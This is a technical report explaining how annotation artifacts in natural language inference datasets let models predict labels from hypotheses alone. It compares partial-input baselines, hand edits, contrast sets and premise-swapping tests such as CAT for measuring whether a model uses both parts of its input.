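# Testing whether language models use their whole input: part-swapping counterfactuals and what they show about few-shot prompting

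## Tasks with two-part inputs and the shortcuts in their datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or a program reads one text, the premise, and decides whether a second text, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). One premise from a widely used dataset reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction, since she is selling them. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label, because the same sentence would be an entailment after a premise about a woman handing out all her bamboo sticks for free, and neutral after a premise about a traffic jam.

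NLI is one of several tasks with a paired input, which has two parts, x1 and x2, that one has to compare to answer. In NLI, x1 is the premise and x2 is the hypothesis. The parts are two sentences in paraphrase detection, a passage and a question in reading comprehension, and an image and a question in visual question answering.

Researchers score models on such tasks by accuracy, the percentage of items labeled correctly. They usually compare it with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is about 33% when three labels are equally common. On the best-known NLI datasets, models that never see the premise score far above this baseline, when they should score near it. They can do this because the hypotheses contain shortcuts, also called spurious correlations, which are features of a dataset that let a model predict the label without the reasoning that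 the task is meant to require.

### How the clues got into the hypotheses

The bamboo-stick pair comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which holds about 570,000 English pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes its construction. The premises were photo captions, and about 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They therefore wrote each sentence to fit a given label. Each worker wrote about 230 hypotheses on average, and someone writing their seventieth false sentence will probably reuse whatever made the last one false.

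*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) looked for these habits by computing the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label, log[p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]. This value is high when a word appears with a label much more often than expected by chance.

Contradictions contain many negation words, such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also often mention sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and cats, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. For neutral hypotheses, the workers tended to add a detail that the premise neither states nor excludes, often an adjective, a superlative or a purpose clause. The neutral hypothesis for the bamboo seller, for example, says she is selling her sticks "to help provide for her family". Entailed hypotheses use more general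 terms, so a dog becomes an animal, a guitar becomes an instrument, and the woman with the two men becomes "at least three people". Length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

The instructions to workers may have caused some of these clues. Bowman and colleagues showed their workers a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the possible one. Gururangan and colleagues think it likely that this sample primed the workers, and the later clues match it closely. But the sample can't explain all of them. For MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus that followed SNLI, workers saw different samples for different kinds of text (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage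 Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). Yet 48% of the development-set pairs that contain a negation are still contradictions, against a base rate of about a third.

Single words can be much more telling than that. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, estimated the probability of a label l given a word w as

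p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

and called words with a lopsided distribution "give-aways". In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" sat in contradictions, as did 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". "Because" pointed to neutral 83% of the time, and "instrument" to entailment 90% of the time. Phrases work as well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, report that 85.2% of the hypotheses with the phrase "video games" carry the label contradiction, presumably because people in photos are so often doing something else.

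Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the clues are many and varied, and deleting a handful of words would not clean the dataset. They also warn against simply discarding the items that have clues. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would make the word a clue that a sentence is neutral or entailed.

Each premise in MNLI appears with a hypothesis for every label, so the premise alone carries no information about which label is right. The shortcut in the dataset is therefore found only in the hypotheses.

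### How far a classifier gets without the premise

Both 2018 papers measured the total effect of these clues by training a classifier on hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, a type of model that reads a sentence word by word. The accuracies in percent were:

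| Test data | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | about 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

"Matched" items come from the same genres as the training data, and "mismatched" items come from genres that are not in it. Poliak and colleagues report MNLI figures for the development set because the test labels were not public. On SNLI, a program that had no means of doing the task could still get two thirds of the answers right.

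Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets. Their classifier beat the majority baseline on six and exactly matched it on the other four. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets where workers wrote hypotheses on request, but the researchers found no clear rule linking how a dataset is built to the size of the gain.

Not every success of this kind comes from a flaw in the data. One of the six datasets contains hypotheses about whether someone or something was sentient in an event. The classifier correctly predicted that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. This relies on knowledge about the world rather than inference from a premise, but it seems harsh to call it cheating. In another dataset, many of the non-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical, and the classifier seems to have relied on the bad grammar, which is clearly a shortcut.

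These numbers come from two classifiers that were modest even for 2018, and stronger models can extract more from the same sentences. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with newer models and got up to 61.7% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone, with the majority baseline still at 35.4%. A classifier trained and tested on only one part of the input is called a partial-input baseline, and it measures how well that part alone predicts the labels in a dataset.

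### The datasets

Elazar and colleagues used ten datasets across four tasks. They also tried SNLI but dropped it because two random photo captions too often describe the same sort of person or scene.

| Dataset | The two parts | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | photo caption and hypothesis | entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| MNLI | sentence from one of ten genres and hypothesis | entailment, neutral or contradiction |
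| WANLI | machine-written premise and hypothesis | entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| RTE | premise and hypothesis | entailment or non-entailment |
| QQP | two questions from the website Quora | paraphrase or not |
| PAWS | two sentences | paraphrase or not |
| SQuAD 2.0 | passage and question | the answer, or that the passage has none |
| DuoRC | film plot and question | the answer, or that the plot has none |
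| NewsQA | news story and question | the answer, or that the story has none |
| VQA 2.0 | image and question | which of several answers is right |
| NLVR2 | two images and a statement | whether the statement is true of the images |

MNLI is the most important dataset for the rest of this report. Its 433,000 pairs cover genres including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls, and Williams and colleagues collected the hypotheses in much the same way as for SNLI. Both datasets were made for earlier models, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses them to evaluate large language models.

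*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to build a better dataset. It started from MNLI examples on which a trained model's predictions kept changing. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, composed new pairs on the same pattern, and human workers then labelled them and occasionally revised them. The 107,885 resulting pairs were therefore labelled after the sentences were written, not before. A fastText classifier that sees only the hypotheses reaches 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% on MNLI cut to the same size, so the hypotheses still leak the label, but less than in MNLI. The premises now leak it too, since a classifier that sees only the WANLI premises gets 42.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 left traces in the text because they gave it slightly different templates for each label.

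RTE is much smaller than the other datasets, with only about 2,500 training pairs, whereas QQP has 364,000 according to *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators* (2022). *Refiner* (2021) describes RTE as drawn from a series of annual entailment challenges.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is one of two common ways to get a language model to do one of these tasks. It takes a model already trained on large amounts of general text and trains it further on the labelled examples of one dataset, which changes the model's parameters. A model fine-tuned on MNLI is trained on several hundred thousand hypotheses with their labels, so it has many chances to learn that hypotheses containing "never" tend to be labelled as contradictions.

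Prompting specifies the task in the input, without changing the model's parameters. In zero-shot prompting, the input contains only the item to be labelled, usually with an instruction. In few-shot prompting, the input also contains solved examples, called demonstrations. There are perhaps three or nine of these, each with a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, followed by the new pair without a label. A few demonstrations seem too few to show how a word like "never" correlates with the labels, so it is less obvious that a prompted model would rely on shortcuts from them.

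### From the dataset to the model

A model with access to both parts may not use a shortcut in the dataset. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an "easy" set, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" set, which it got wrong. They tested three NLI models of the time, all trained on full pairs. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues.

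Liu and colleagues made a stricter hard set for HypoNLI, keeping only items in which every give-away phrase they had found in the hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a bare-chested man and the entailed hypothesis mentions "a gentleman with no chest hair", where "no" suggests contradiction. RoBERTa, a much stronger model pretrained on large amounts of text, correctly labeled 98.9% of the easy SNLI items and 75.8% of the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 96.5% and 81.4%.

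These gaps don't prove that the models skip the premise. A model that followed only the listed phrases would get all of the stricter hard items wrong, and RoBERTa got most of them right. Shortcuts may also not explain all of the drop, since pairs that go against the usual pattern may simply be harder to judge. The models probably use both the premise and the clues, but neither experiment can show how much they use each, because neither tests how changing the premise affects the answer.

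Elazar and colleagues call a model attentive to a part of its input if its answer depends on that part. Attentiveness does not refer to attention weights, the numbers many neural networks use to set how much each word contributes when they combine the words of a text. People often read those weights as a record of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that reading on recurrent networks, with SNLI among their datasets. They found that it mostly fails, because they could often shuffle the weights or substitute very different ones and get almost the same prediction. The weights held up better in simpler networks that just average their words, and the main experiments did not cover transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The result is therefore narrower than the title suggests, but it is still a good reason not to infer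 attentiveness from attention weights.

Attentiveness concerns only a model's inputs and outputs. The question is whether a model given both the premise and the hypothesis still uses only one of them.

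## Choosing a measurement: train on one part, delete, edit or swap

To test whether a model uses the premise, researchers change the premise and see what happens to the answers. The four common methods are to train a new model without premises, delete the premise from an existing model's input, edit the premise by hand, and swap it for another example's premise. Each method produces a percentage, but these percentages measure different things and are easy to confuse.

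In the earlier example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, the hypothesis is that she is not taking money for any of them, and the label is "contradiction". If M, a full-input model (one trained on premises and hypotheses together), predicts "contradiction", it may have compared the two sentences or reacted to the word "not".

### Training a new model without the premise

A partial-input baseline is a separate model from M, trained from scratch on hypotheses alone, so a high score shows that the hypotheses in the dataset contain clues to the labels. M has different parameters and was trained on different inputs, so it may or may not have learned to use the same clues.

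The same confusion arises in statistics, where people often rate a variable's importance by fitting one model with it and another without it, then comparing their errors. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that this comparison involves two models, so it describes the fitting procedure they share, not how much either model relies on the variable. In NLI, a gap between a full-input model and a hypothesis-only model shows that premises helped during training, but not what the full-input model does with the premise of any particular item.

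### Deleting the premise

One way to avoid a second model is to give M the hypothesis alone and check whether it still answers "contradiction". Elazar and colleagues call this the naive solution and reject it because M's training data had no items without a premise. If the answer changes, the reason may be that M relied on the premise or that the input was unlike its training data.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. M may never use the premise, or it may use the premise when there is one and rely on the wording of the hypothesis only when the premise is missing.

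Testing M on the kind of input it was trained on requires a complete pair with a different premise. Retraining on shortened inputs would also make the test inputs match the training inputs, but it would produce a different model, a partial-input baseline.

### Putting in a different premise

In an editing test, someone rewrites the premise so that another label becomes correct. If the woman now hands out her sticks for free, M's answer should change from contradiction to entailment. Because the editor chose the new label, the test can show whether M's answer changed and whether the new answer is right. But people have to write and check every edit.

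A swap test takes the new premise from another example, so a program can run it on a whole dataset without anyone writing new text. But no one has labeled the new pairs, so the test works only for tasks that have a default label, the one expected for two unrelated parts. In three-label NLI, the default is neutral, but when Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 swapped pairs from SNLI, neutral was correct for only 70% of them. A random pair may also be unlike anything in M's training data, though it is still a complete pair of ordinary sentences.

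Using a baseline instead of editing or swapping takes less thought, but it can mislead whether the baseline scores low or high.

### Datasets with a low baseline and a shortcut

A dataset can be flawed even when a partial-input baseline scores near chance, a result researchers have often taken as a sign that the dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model cannot beat chance on this version because each hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a full-input model can get the answer from the premise.

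A premise-only baseline would expose that trick at once, so for the second version they hid the label in both parts. They added one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis, and the two together determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
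| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so each code word on its own is compatible with all three labels. In the extreme version, the dataset consists only of these nine combinations. Neither baseline can then beat chance, but a model that sees the full input can label every example correctly without reading a sentence.

A swap test wouldn't expose this shortcut either, because a model that uses only the code words would change its answer whenever the premise's code word changed, which would happen in about two thirds of random swaps. Its answers would depend on the premise without the model doing any inference.

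Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained transformer, on SNLI. It reached 88.28% accuracy with full pairs and 70.10% with hypotheses alone. When they added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis-only input, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The 4.5-point gain amounts to 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong, which researchers would have called "hard".

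In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the last noun of the premise is "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly predicted entailment. With "camera" added, the model correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because the training set has similar pairs in which a child smiles at a camera.

Feng and colleagues regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader, which seems a little strong. People tend to smile at cameras, and in another of the paper's examples the noun "train" makes it more likely that a little boy is playing with toys. A person could use such hints, though only for guessing. Either way, full-input models could have used the pattern, and the hypothesis-only baseline could not detect it.

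Filtering a dataset against partial-input models has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers selected wrong answers that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers had trouble telling from the right ones. BERT, which was given the full input, then solved it easily.

### Models that use the premise despite a high baseline

The opposite mistake is to assume from a high baseline that full-input models trained on the same data ignore the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares such a model to a person who learns a task from examples full of giveaway clues. The person has to use the clues if the teacher hides the premises, but may still learn to do the task properly if the teacher shows everything.

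They tested this on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, using two datasets, SNLI and δ-NLI. Each δ-NLI example has a premise, a neutral hypothesis and a third sentence, called an update, and the model decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a dim restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the update that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. Updates contain clues much as SNLI hypotheses do. For δ-NLI, they evaluated only on δ-SNLI, the part built on SNLI.

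Srikanth and Rudinger first compared partial-input and full-input versions of the model. Accuracy was 70% with partial input and 91% with full input on SNLI, and 65% and 82% on δ-SNLI. The full-input models were also generally more confident in the correct label. This is weak evidence that they use the context, since it again compares two models, and Srikanth and Rudinger say only that the result hints at it. Their second experiment tested the full-input models directly.

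For this, they edited 600 test examples by hand, 300 from each dataset. They chose only examples that either the partial-input RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words classifier had labeled correctly, because those were the most likely to contain clues. In SNLI they kept the hypothesis and edited the premise, with 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes. In δ-SNLI they kept the premise and the update and edited the hypothesis, with 150 examples for each direction of label change.

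In one SNLI example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, she is on the ox's back in the Sahara, so the label changes to entailment.

One author wrote the edits and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the old or the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-SNLI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The full-input model had not trained on any edited examples. Its accuracy in percent on the edited SNLI pairs was:

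| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

On δ-SNLI it scored 76% when the edit turned a weakening update into a strengthening one, and 75% in the other direction.

A model that ignored the edited part would have repeated its old answers, so every answer that had been right would now be wrong. RoBERTa did much better than that. To check that the edits had not introduced easy word clues, Srikanth and Rudinger also ran bag-of-words models on the full edited examples. These scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on δ-SNLI, far below the 33% and 50% expected from random guessing. Some of that deficit comes from the selection, which favored items that these models had originally got right. The low scores still mean that simple word clues mostly pointed to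 the old, now incorrect label, and that RoBERTa usually answered correctly despite them.

Accuracy was above 70% on δ-SNLI and averaged about 73% on SNLI, but it was only 42% on SNLI's neutral-to-entailment edits, so Srikanth and Rudinger's summary of their results as consistently above 70% does not hold for every type of edit. With 50 examples, sampling error could plausibly move the 42% by about 14 points either way, which is not enough to reach the 76% of the next-lowest group. All these accuracies are the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably score somewhat lower.

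In an appendix, they call this the hardest kind of edit and show that the model often stayed confident in "neutral". The model may have followed clues in the hypothesis, such as the details that crowd workers often added to neutral sentences. Or those details may make entailment harder to recognize, because the premise has to support every one of them. Entailment is not hard for the model in general, since contradiction-to-entailment edits reached 90%. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly right.

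The study therefore shows that a model can use the premise on most items full of clues, even when the partial-input baseline is high. It covers only one fairly small model and two closely related datasets, and Elazar and colleagues later found that the answer varies with the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems about right.

### Contrast sets and the cost of editing

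In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend editing by hand for datasets in general, not just for testing whether models neglect premises. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test item, most of which change the correct label. Experts, preferably the people who made the dataset, write the variations without looking at a model's answers, so that the set is not biased towards one model's quirks.

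Each example in the NLVR2 dataset pairs two images with a statement. One statement says that two similarly colored and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes it false, and so does replacing one of the images.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. They report accuracy on the new items and consistency, the percentage of sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. On NLVR2, the accuracy of LXMERT, an image-and-text transformer, fell from 76.4% on the original items to 61.1% on the new ones, and its consistency was 30.1%. Scores fell most on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset that requires arithmetic, from 79.9 to 54.2.

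The new items were not much harder for people. Some of the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using items others wrote. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on film reviews and by at most 6.8 points on any dataset.

These results do not directly measure whether a model uses a given part, because the edits may change either part and a model can fail as easily by misjudging the new text as by ignoring it. Success is also limited evidence. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, since a few edits can reveal an error near an item but can't rule out errors there.

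For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Edits for grammatical parsing took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues thought it would be hard to automate edits that change the label, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. That objection is weaker now that GPT-3 has written the pairs in WANLI, though people still had to label them.

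A few dozen hours is not much for the makers of a dataset, but it adds up for someone comparing many models on many datasets. Swapping is most useful for these large comparisons.

### Swapping parts and measuring lost accuracy

Statisticians were swapping parts of inputs long before CAT. In 2001, random forests, which combine many decision trees, came with a way to measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values among the examples and recording how much accuracy the model loses. Fisher and colleagues extended this idea to any prediction model and called the measure model reliance.

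Let f be the model, X1 and X2 the two parts of its input, and Y the correct answer. The loss L says how bad a prediction is. For a classifier it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ordinary expected loss is

e_orig(f) = E[L(f, (Y, X1, X2))]

Now draw two independent examples, a and b. Keep the answer and the second part of b, but take the first part from a:

e_switch(f) = E[L(f, (Y_b, X1_a, X2_b))]

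Model reliance on X1 is the ratio of the two:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

If swapping premises raises a model's error rate from 10% to 40%, its model reliance on the premise is 4. A value of 1 means the swap did not change the loss. To estimate e_switch, the expected loss after swapping, one can combine each first part with the second part of every other example, which takes n(n − 1) predictions for n examples. Exchanging first parts between two halves of the data is faster.

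In model reliance, Y_b is still the old answer after a swap. Even if the bamboo hypothesis is now paired with a premise about traffic, "contradiction" counts as correct. The measure therefore shows how much the model's accuracy on the original task depends on having the right premise.

CAT uses the same kind of swap but counts changed answers instead of lost accuracy. Suppose M wrongly calls an entailed hypothesis a contradiction and switches to neutral after the swap. Both answers are wrong by the old label, so the loss stays the same and the switch doesn't affect model reliance. CAT counts it as a change, which is reasonable because M's answer did depend on the premise. Fisher and colleagues mention an earlier measure by Datta and colleagues (2016) that is closer to CAT because it records how much predictions change under shuffling, whether or not the loss changes.

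For inputs that combine text, images or sound, *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) replaces the ratio with a difference, the model's normal accuracy minus its accuracy with one part shuffled. To compare tasks, they divide this difference by 1 minus the majority baseline. To compare models on the same task, they divide it by the model's normal accuracy.

The measures differ even in an idealized case with a perfect NLI model, three equally common labels, and swaps that always produce a neutral pair. After the swap, the model always predicts "neutral", which matches the old label a third of the time. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 33.3%, a loss of 66.7 points. The Perceptual Score is then 100% with the first adjustment and 66.7% with the second. Model reliance is undefined because the original error is zero. CAT excludes the items that the model originally labeled neutral and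 gives 100%. A model that ignores the premise has a model reliance of 1 and scores zero on the other measures.

Gat and colleagues found a good example of a model that scores well while neglecting part of its input. VQA-CP is a version of the visual question answering data in which the common answers differ between the training and test sets, so models can't succeed by remembering the usual answer to each type of question. A method called CSS reached 57.9% accuracy on it, against 52.2% for an earlier method, LMH. But on yes/no questions, CSS scored 83.1% with the correct images and 82.5% with random ones.

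Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS did well because its extra training examples changed how often each answer appears in training. They trained LMH on samples from CSS, with the images and questions unmodified, and it reached 57.5%.

They also describe a consistent trend of newer, more accurate models using images less, but their results on VQA 2.0 barely show this trend. LXMERT, the most accurate of the four models there, has an image score of 47.2% after adjustment for its accuracy, and the other three range from 45.5% to 48.6%.

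*SHAPE* (2022) objects that the Perceptual Score also reflects how strongly the parts correlate in the dataset, because shuffling breaks those correlations. It adds that replacements from the same class and from other classes push the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out. This second problem should matter less when swapping premises in MNLI, where each premise appears with every label and so belongs to no single class.

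### Using both parts without comparing them

A model's answers can depend on both parts even if it never relates one to the other. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call such a model additive. For a text t and an image v, its score for each label is a sum:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

In an additive model, the image's contribution to each label's score doesn't depend on the text. Swapping the image can still change the answer, so an additive model may do well on a swap test. For instance, both premises and hypotheses in WANLI leak the label, so a model could in principle add up two shortcuts and appear to attend to both parts.

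Additive models are very limited when a task requires comparing parts of the input. If each of two parts has one yes-or-no feature, an additive model can represent 14 of the 16 possible rules for combining the two features. The two exceptions are the simplest comparisons, "the features match" and "the features differ". Hessel and Lee also sampled over five million random logical rules for parts with three features each and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly.

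To test whether a trained model benefits from relating text and image, researchers can compute its closest additive approximation, called EMAP. They run the model on every combination of the N texts and N images in a test set, including mismatched pairs. For each original pair, they add the text's average score over all images to the image's average score over all texts, then subtract the overall average. If the resulting predictions are as accurate as the model's own, relating text and image did not help the model on that dataset.

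They first checked the method on artificial data that requires comparing the parts, where the approximation lowered a neural network's score from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. On VQA 2.0, it lowered LXMERT's score from 70.3% to 40.5%, so LXMERT does relate questions to images there. On six of seven tasks built on social media posts, such as predicting the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, the approximation did about as well as the best model that could relate the text to the image.

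Hessel and Lee suggest that the method could also test premises and hypotheses in NLI. It would give information that CAT can't, but while CAT needs only the model's answers, this method needs the model's numerical score for each label and either N² predictions or repeated runs on smaller samples.

### Matching the procedure to the question

The table lists the procedure that suits each question and the conclusion that the result supports. It also includes deletion, although deletion rarely answers the question people have in mind.

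| Question | Procedure | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does one part of the data give away the label? | Train and test a new model on that part | A high score means that the part predicts the label. A low score means that this model found no usable pattern in that part. Neither describes a full-input model. |
| What does a full-input model do with incomplete input? | Delete one part and run the same model | How the model answers when a part is missing, but not why. |
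| Does the model respond correctly when a change to one part changes the right answer? | Edit that part by hand and run the same model | Correct answers show that the model can use the part on such items. Errors may come from ignoring the part or from misjudging it. |
| Does the model's answer depend on one part? | Swap that part and count changed answers, as in CAT | How often the answer depends on the part, among items where the model did not start from the default label. The dependence need not involve sound reasoning. |
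| How much of the model's accuracy depends on one part? | Swap that part and measure the lost accuracy, as in model reliance or the Perceptual Score | How much worse the model does on the original labels without the right partner for the other part. |
| Does relating the two parts make the model more accurate? | Compare the model with its closest additive approximation | A drop in accuracy means that relating the parts helps on this dataset. No drop means that it doesn't help this model there. |

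## Running the swap test step by step

CAT needs only a model's answers, so researchers can run it on a commercial model whose parameters and internal scores are private. It doesn't need correct labels, but Elazar and colleagues stress that researchers should report the score alongside ordinary accuracy, which requires them.

One of their examples has the premise "The other men shuffled." and the hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around." Suppose a model answers "entailment". If we then replace the premise with "The dog barked.", the two sentences are unrelated, and a model that compares them should switch to "neutral".

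### The procedure

The test runs on a development set, the part of a dataset that researchers hold back from training. To score a model's attentiveness to x1:

1. Run the model on every pair in the development set and store its answers.
2. Drop every item for which the model gave the default label.
3. For each remaining item, draw k = 5 other items at random from the same development set and take x1 from each. If a borrowed x1 is identical to the one it should replace, draw again.
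4. Run the model on the five new pairs, each made of a borrowed x1 and the item's own x2.
5. Count how many of the new answers differ from the stored answer, and divide by the number of swaps.

This report adds the second draw in step 3 to the published procedure because a random draw sometimes returns the text it was supposed to replace. This happens because each MNLI premise appears in three items and a SQuAD passage usually comes with several questions.

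Drawing the replacement text from the same development set keeps it similar to the original in length and style. It also avoids giving a fine-tuned model a premise it saw in training. WANLI has no development set, so Elazar and colleagues used 5,000 random items from its training set for evaluation.

To write the score as a formula, let M(x1, x2) be the label that the model gives to a pair, and let d be the default label. The model's original answer to item i is a_i = M(x1_i, x2_i). S is the set of items with a_i ≠ d, and n is the number of items in S. For the r-th swap of item i, the program draws an item j and gets the answer b_ir = M(x1_j, x2_i). The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

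attentiveness = 100 / (n · k) × Σ_{i in S} Σ_{r = 1 to k} 1[b_ir ≠ a_i]

default-label rate = 100 / (n · k) × Σ_{i in S} Σ_{r = 1 to k} 1[b_ir = d]

No item in S starts with the default label, so every swap that ends on it also counts as a change. The default-label rate therefore can't exceed attentiveness. In a two-label task, the measures are equal because any change must be to the default. In three-label NLI, they differ whenever a model changes its prediction from entailment to contradiction or back.

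A language model that picks its words partly at random may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and the test would count the difference as attentiveness. Elazar and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. If a model doesn't allow this, one can run the original pairs twice to measure how often the answer changes without a swap.

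Malformed replies cause a similar problem. The T5 models that Elazar and colleagues prompted failed to produce valid labels on PAWS. A program that only compares strings would count a malformed reply as a changed answer, so these replies need to be counted separately.

### Changed answers or accuracy

Elazar and colleagues write that they "use accuracy", but a few sentences later they say they compute how often the model changes its prediction. If the default label counts as the correct answer, accuracy on swapped pairs is the default-label rate. In NLI, that could be much lower than the rate of changed predictions.

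In both their step-by-step definition and introduction, the score counts changes. Their hand check of the data fits this, since it tested whether the old answer was wrong for the new pair, not whether the default label was right. The published scores therefore most likely measure attentiveness as defined above.

One table in their appendix indirectly supports this. The caption describes the figures as accuracy on ordinary, unswapped data, but that conflicts with the accuracies they report elsewhere. For GPT-3 on MNLI with one tuple of demonstrations (one solved example of each label), the table gives 31.3%, while the ordinary accuracy is 74.9%. The 31.3% would make more sense as accuracy on swapped pairs. If so, the attentiveness of 66.0% that they report for the same setting must count something looser, presumably any change of answer. This explanation is a guess, but the possible 35-point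 gap between the two measures is a good reason to compute both, which requires no extra queries.

### Which part to swap

The known shortcuts in MNLI are in the hypothesis, so a model might ignore the premise, and the test should swap the premise to check. In WANLI, the premise and the hypothesis each contain clues to the label, so both swaps are worth running.

The test needs both a premise swap and a hypothesis swap. A model that used only the premise would often change its answer when the premise changed, so it could score high on the premise swap. Only the hypothesis swap would show that it ignored the hypothesis.

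Naming each score after the part replaced helps because it is easy to mix up which part a score describes. Elazar and colleagues swapped each part in turn on the two image datasets. On VQA 2.0, the image-and-text model BLIP changed its answer after 65.1% of image swaps and 89.6% of question swaps. By their definition, its answers depended more on the question than on the image, but they write that the models are more attentive to the images, which looks like a slip.

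### Default labels for each task

The table gives each dataset's default label and the percentage of 50 hand-checked swaps after which the model's old answer was wrong.

| Dataset | Default label | Old answer wrong after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, WANLI | neutral | 100% |
| RTE | non-entailment | 100% |
| QQP, PAWS | not-paraphrase | 100% |
| DuoRC | no-answer | 100% |
| SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA | no-answer | 98% |
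| NLVR2 | false | 96% |
| VQA 2.0 | no-answer | 92% |

The two parts of most swapped pairs are unrelated, as intended. In one pair from RTE, the first part is about an investment firm's plans for its shares in Marks & Spencer, and the second is a claim that there are 32 pandas in the wild in China. A swap from DuoRC pairs the question "What is Ana's profession?" with the plot of a martial arts film about a teenager from Boston.

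The default label suits some tasks better than others. In NLVR2 it is "false", because a statement such as "There is a smartphone in the right image" is false of most random images. In VQA 2.0 it is "no-answer", but a question such as whether it is raining has an answer for almost any outdoor photo. Even a perfect model would then have a low default-label rate, so it makes more sense to count how often the answer changes.

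Reading comprehension is the reverse case. A model that copies its answers from the passage nearly always has to change its answer when the passage changes, even if it picks a phrase at random. It is more informative to measure how often the model correctly finds that the passage has no answer.

With a prompted model, the instructions also have to cover unrelated pairs. The MNLI prompt of Elazar and colleagues does this by telling the model to answer "Neutral" when the hypothesis neither follows from the premise nor disagrees with it. Their RTE prompt asks for "Not entailment" if the hypothesis "disagrees with the Text", which doesn't clearly cover the swapped pair about pandas and an investment firm, since the two sentences are unrelated. The models still gave the expected answer almost every time.

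### Why default-label answers drop out

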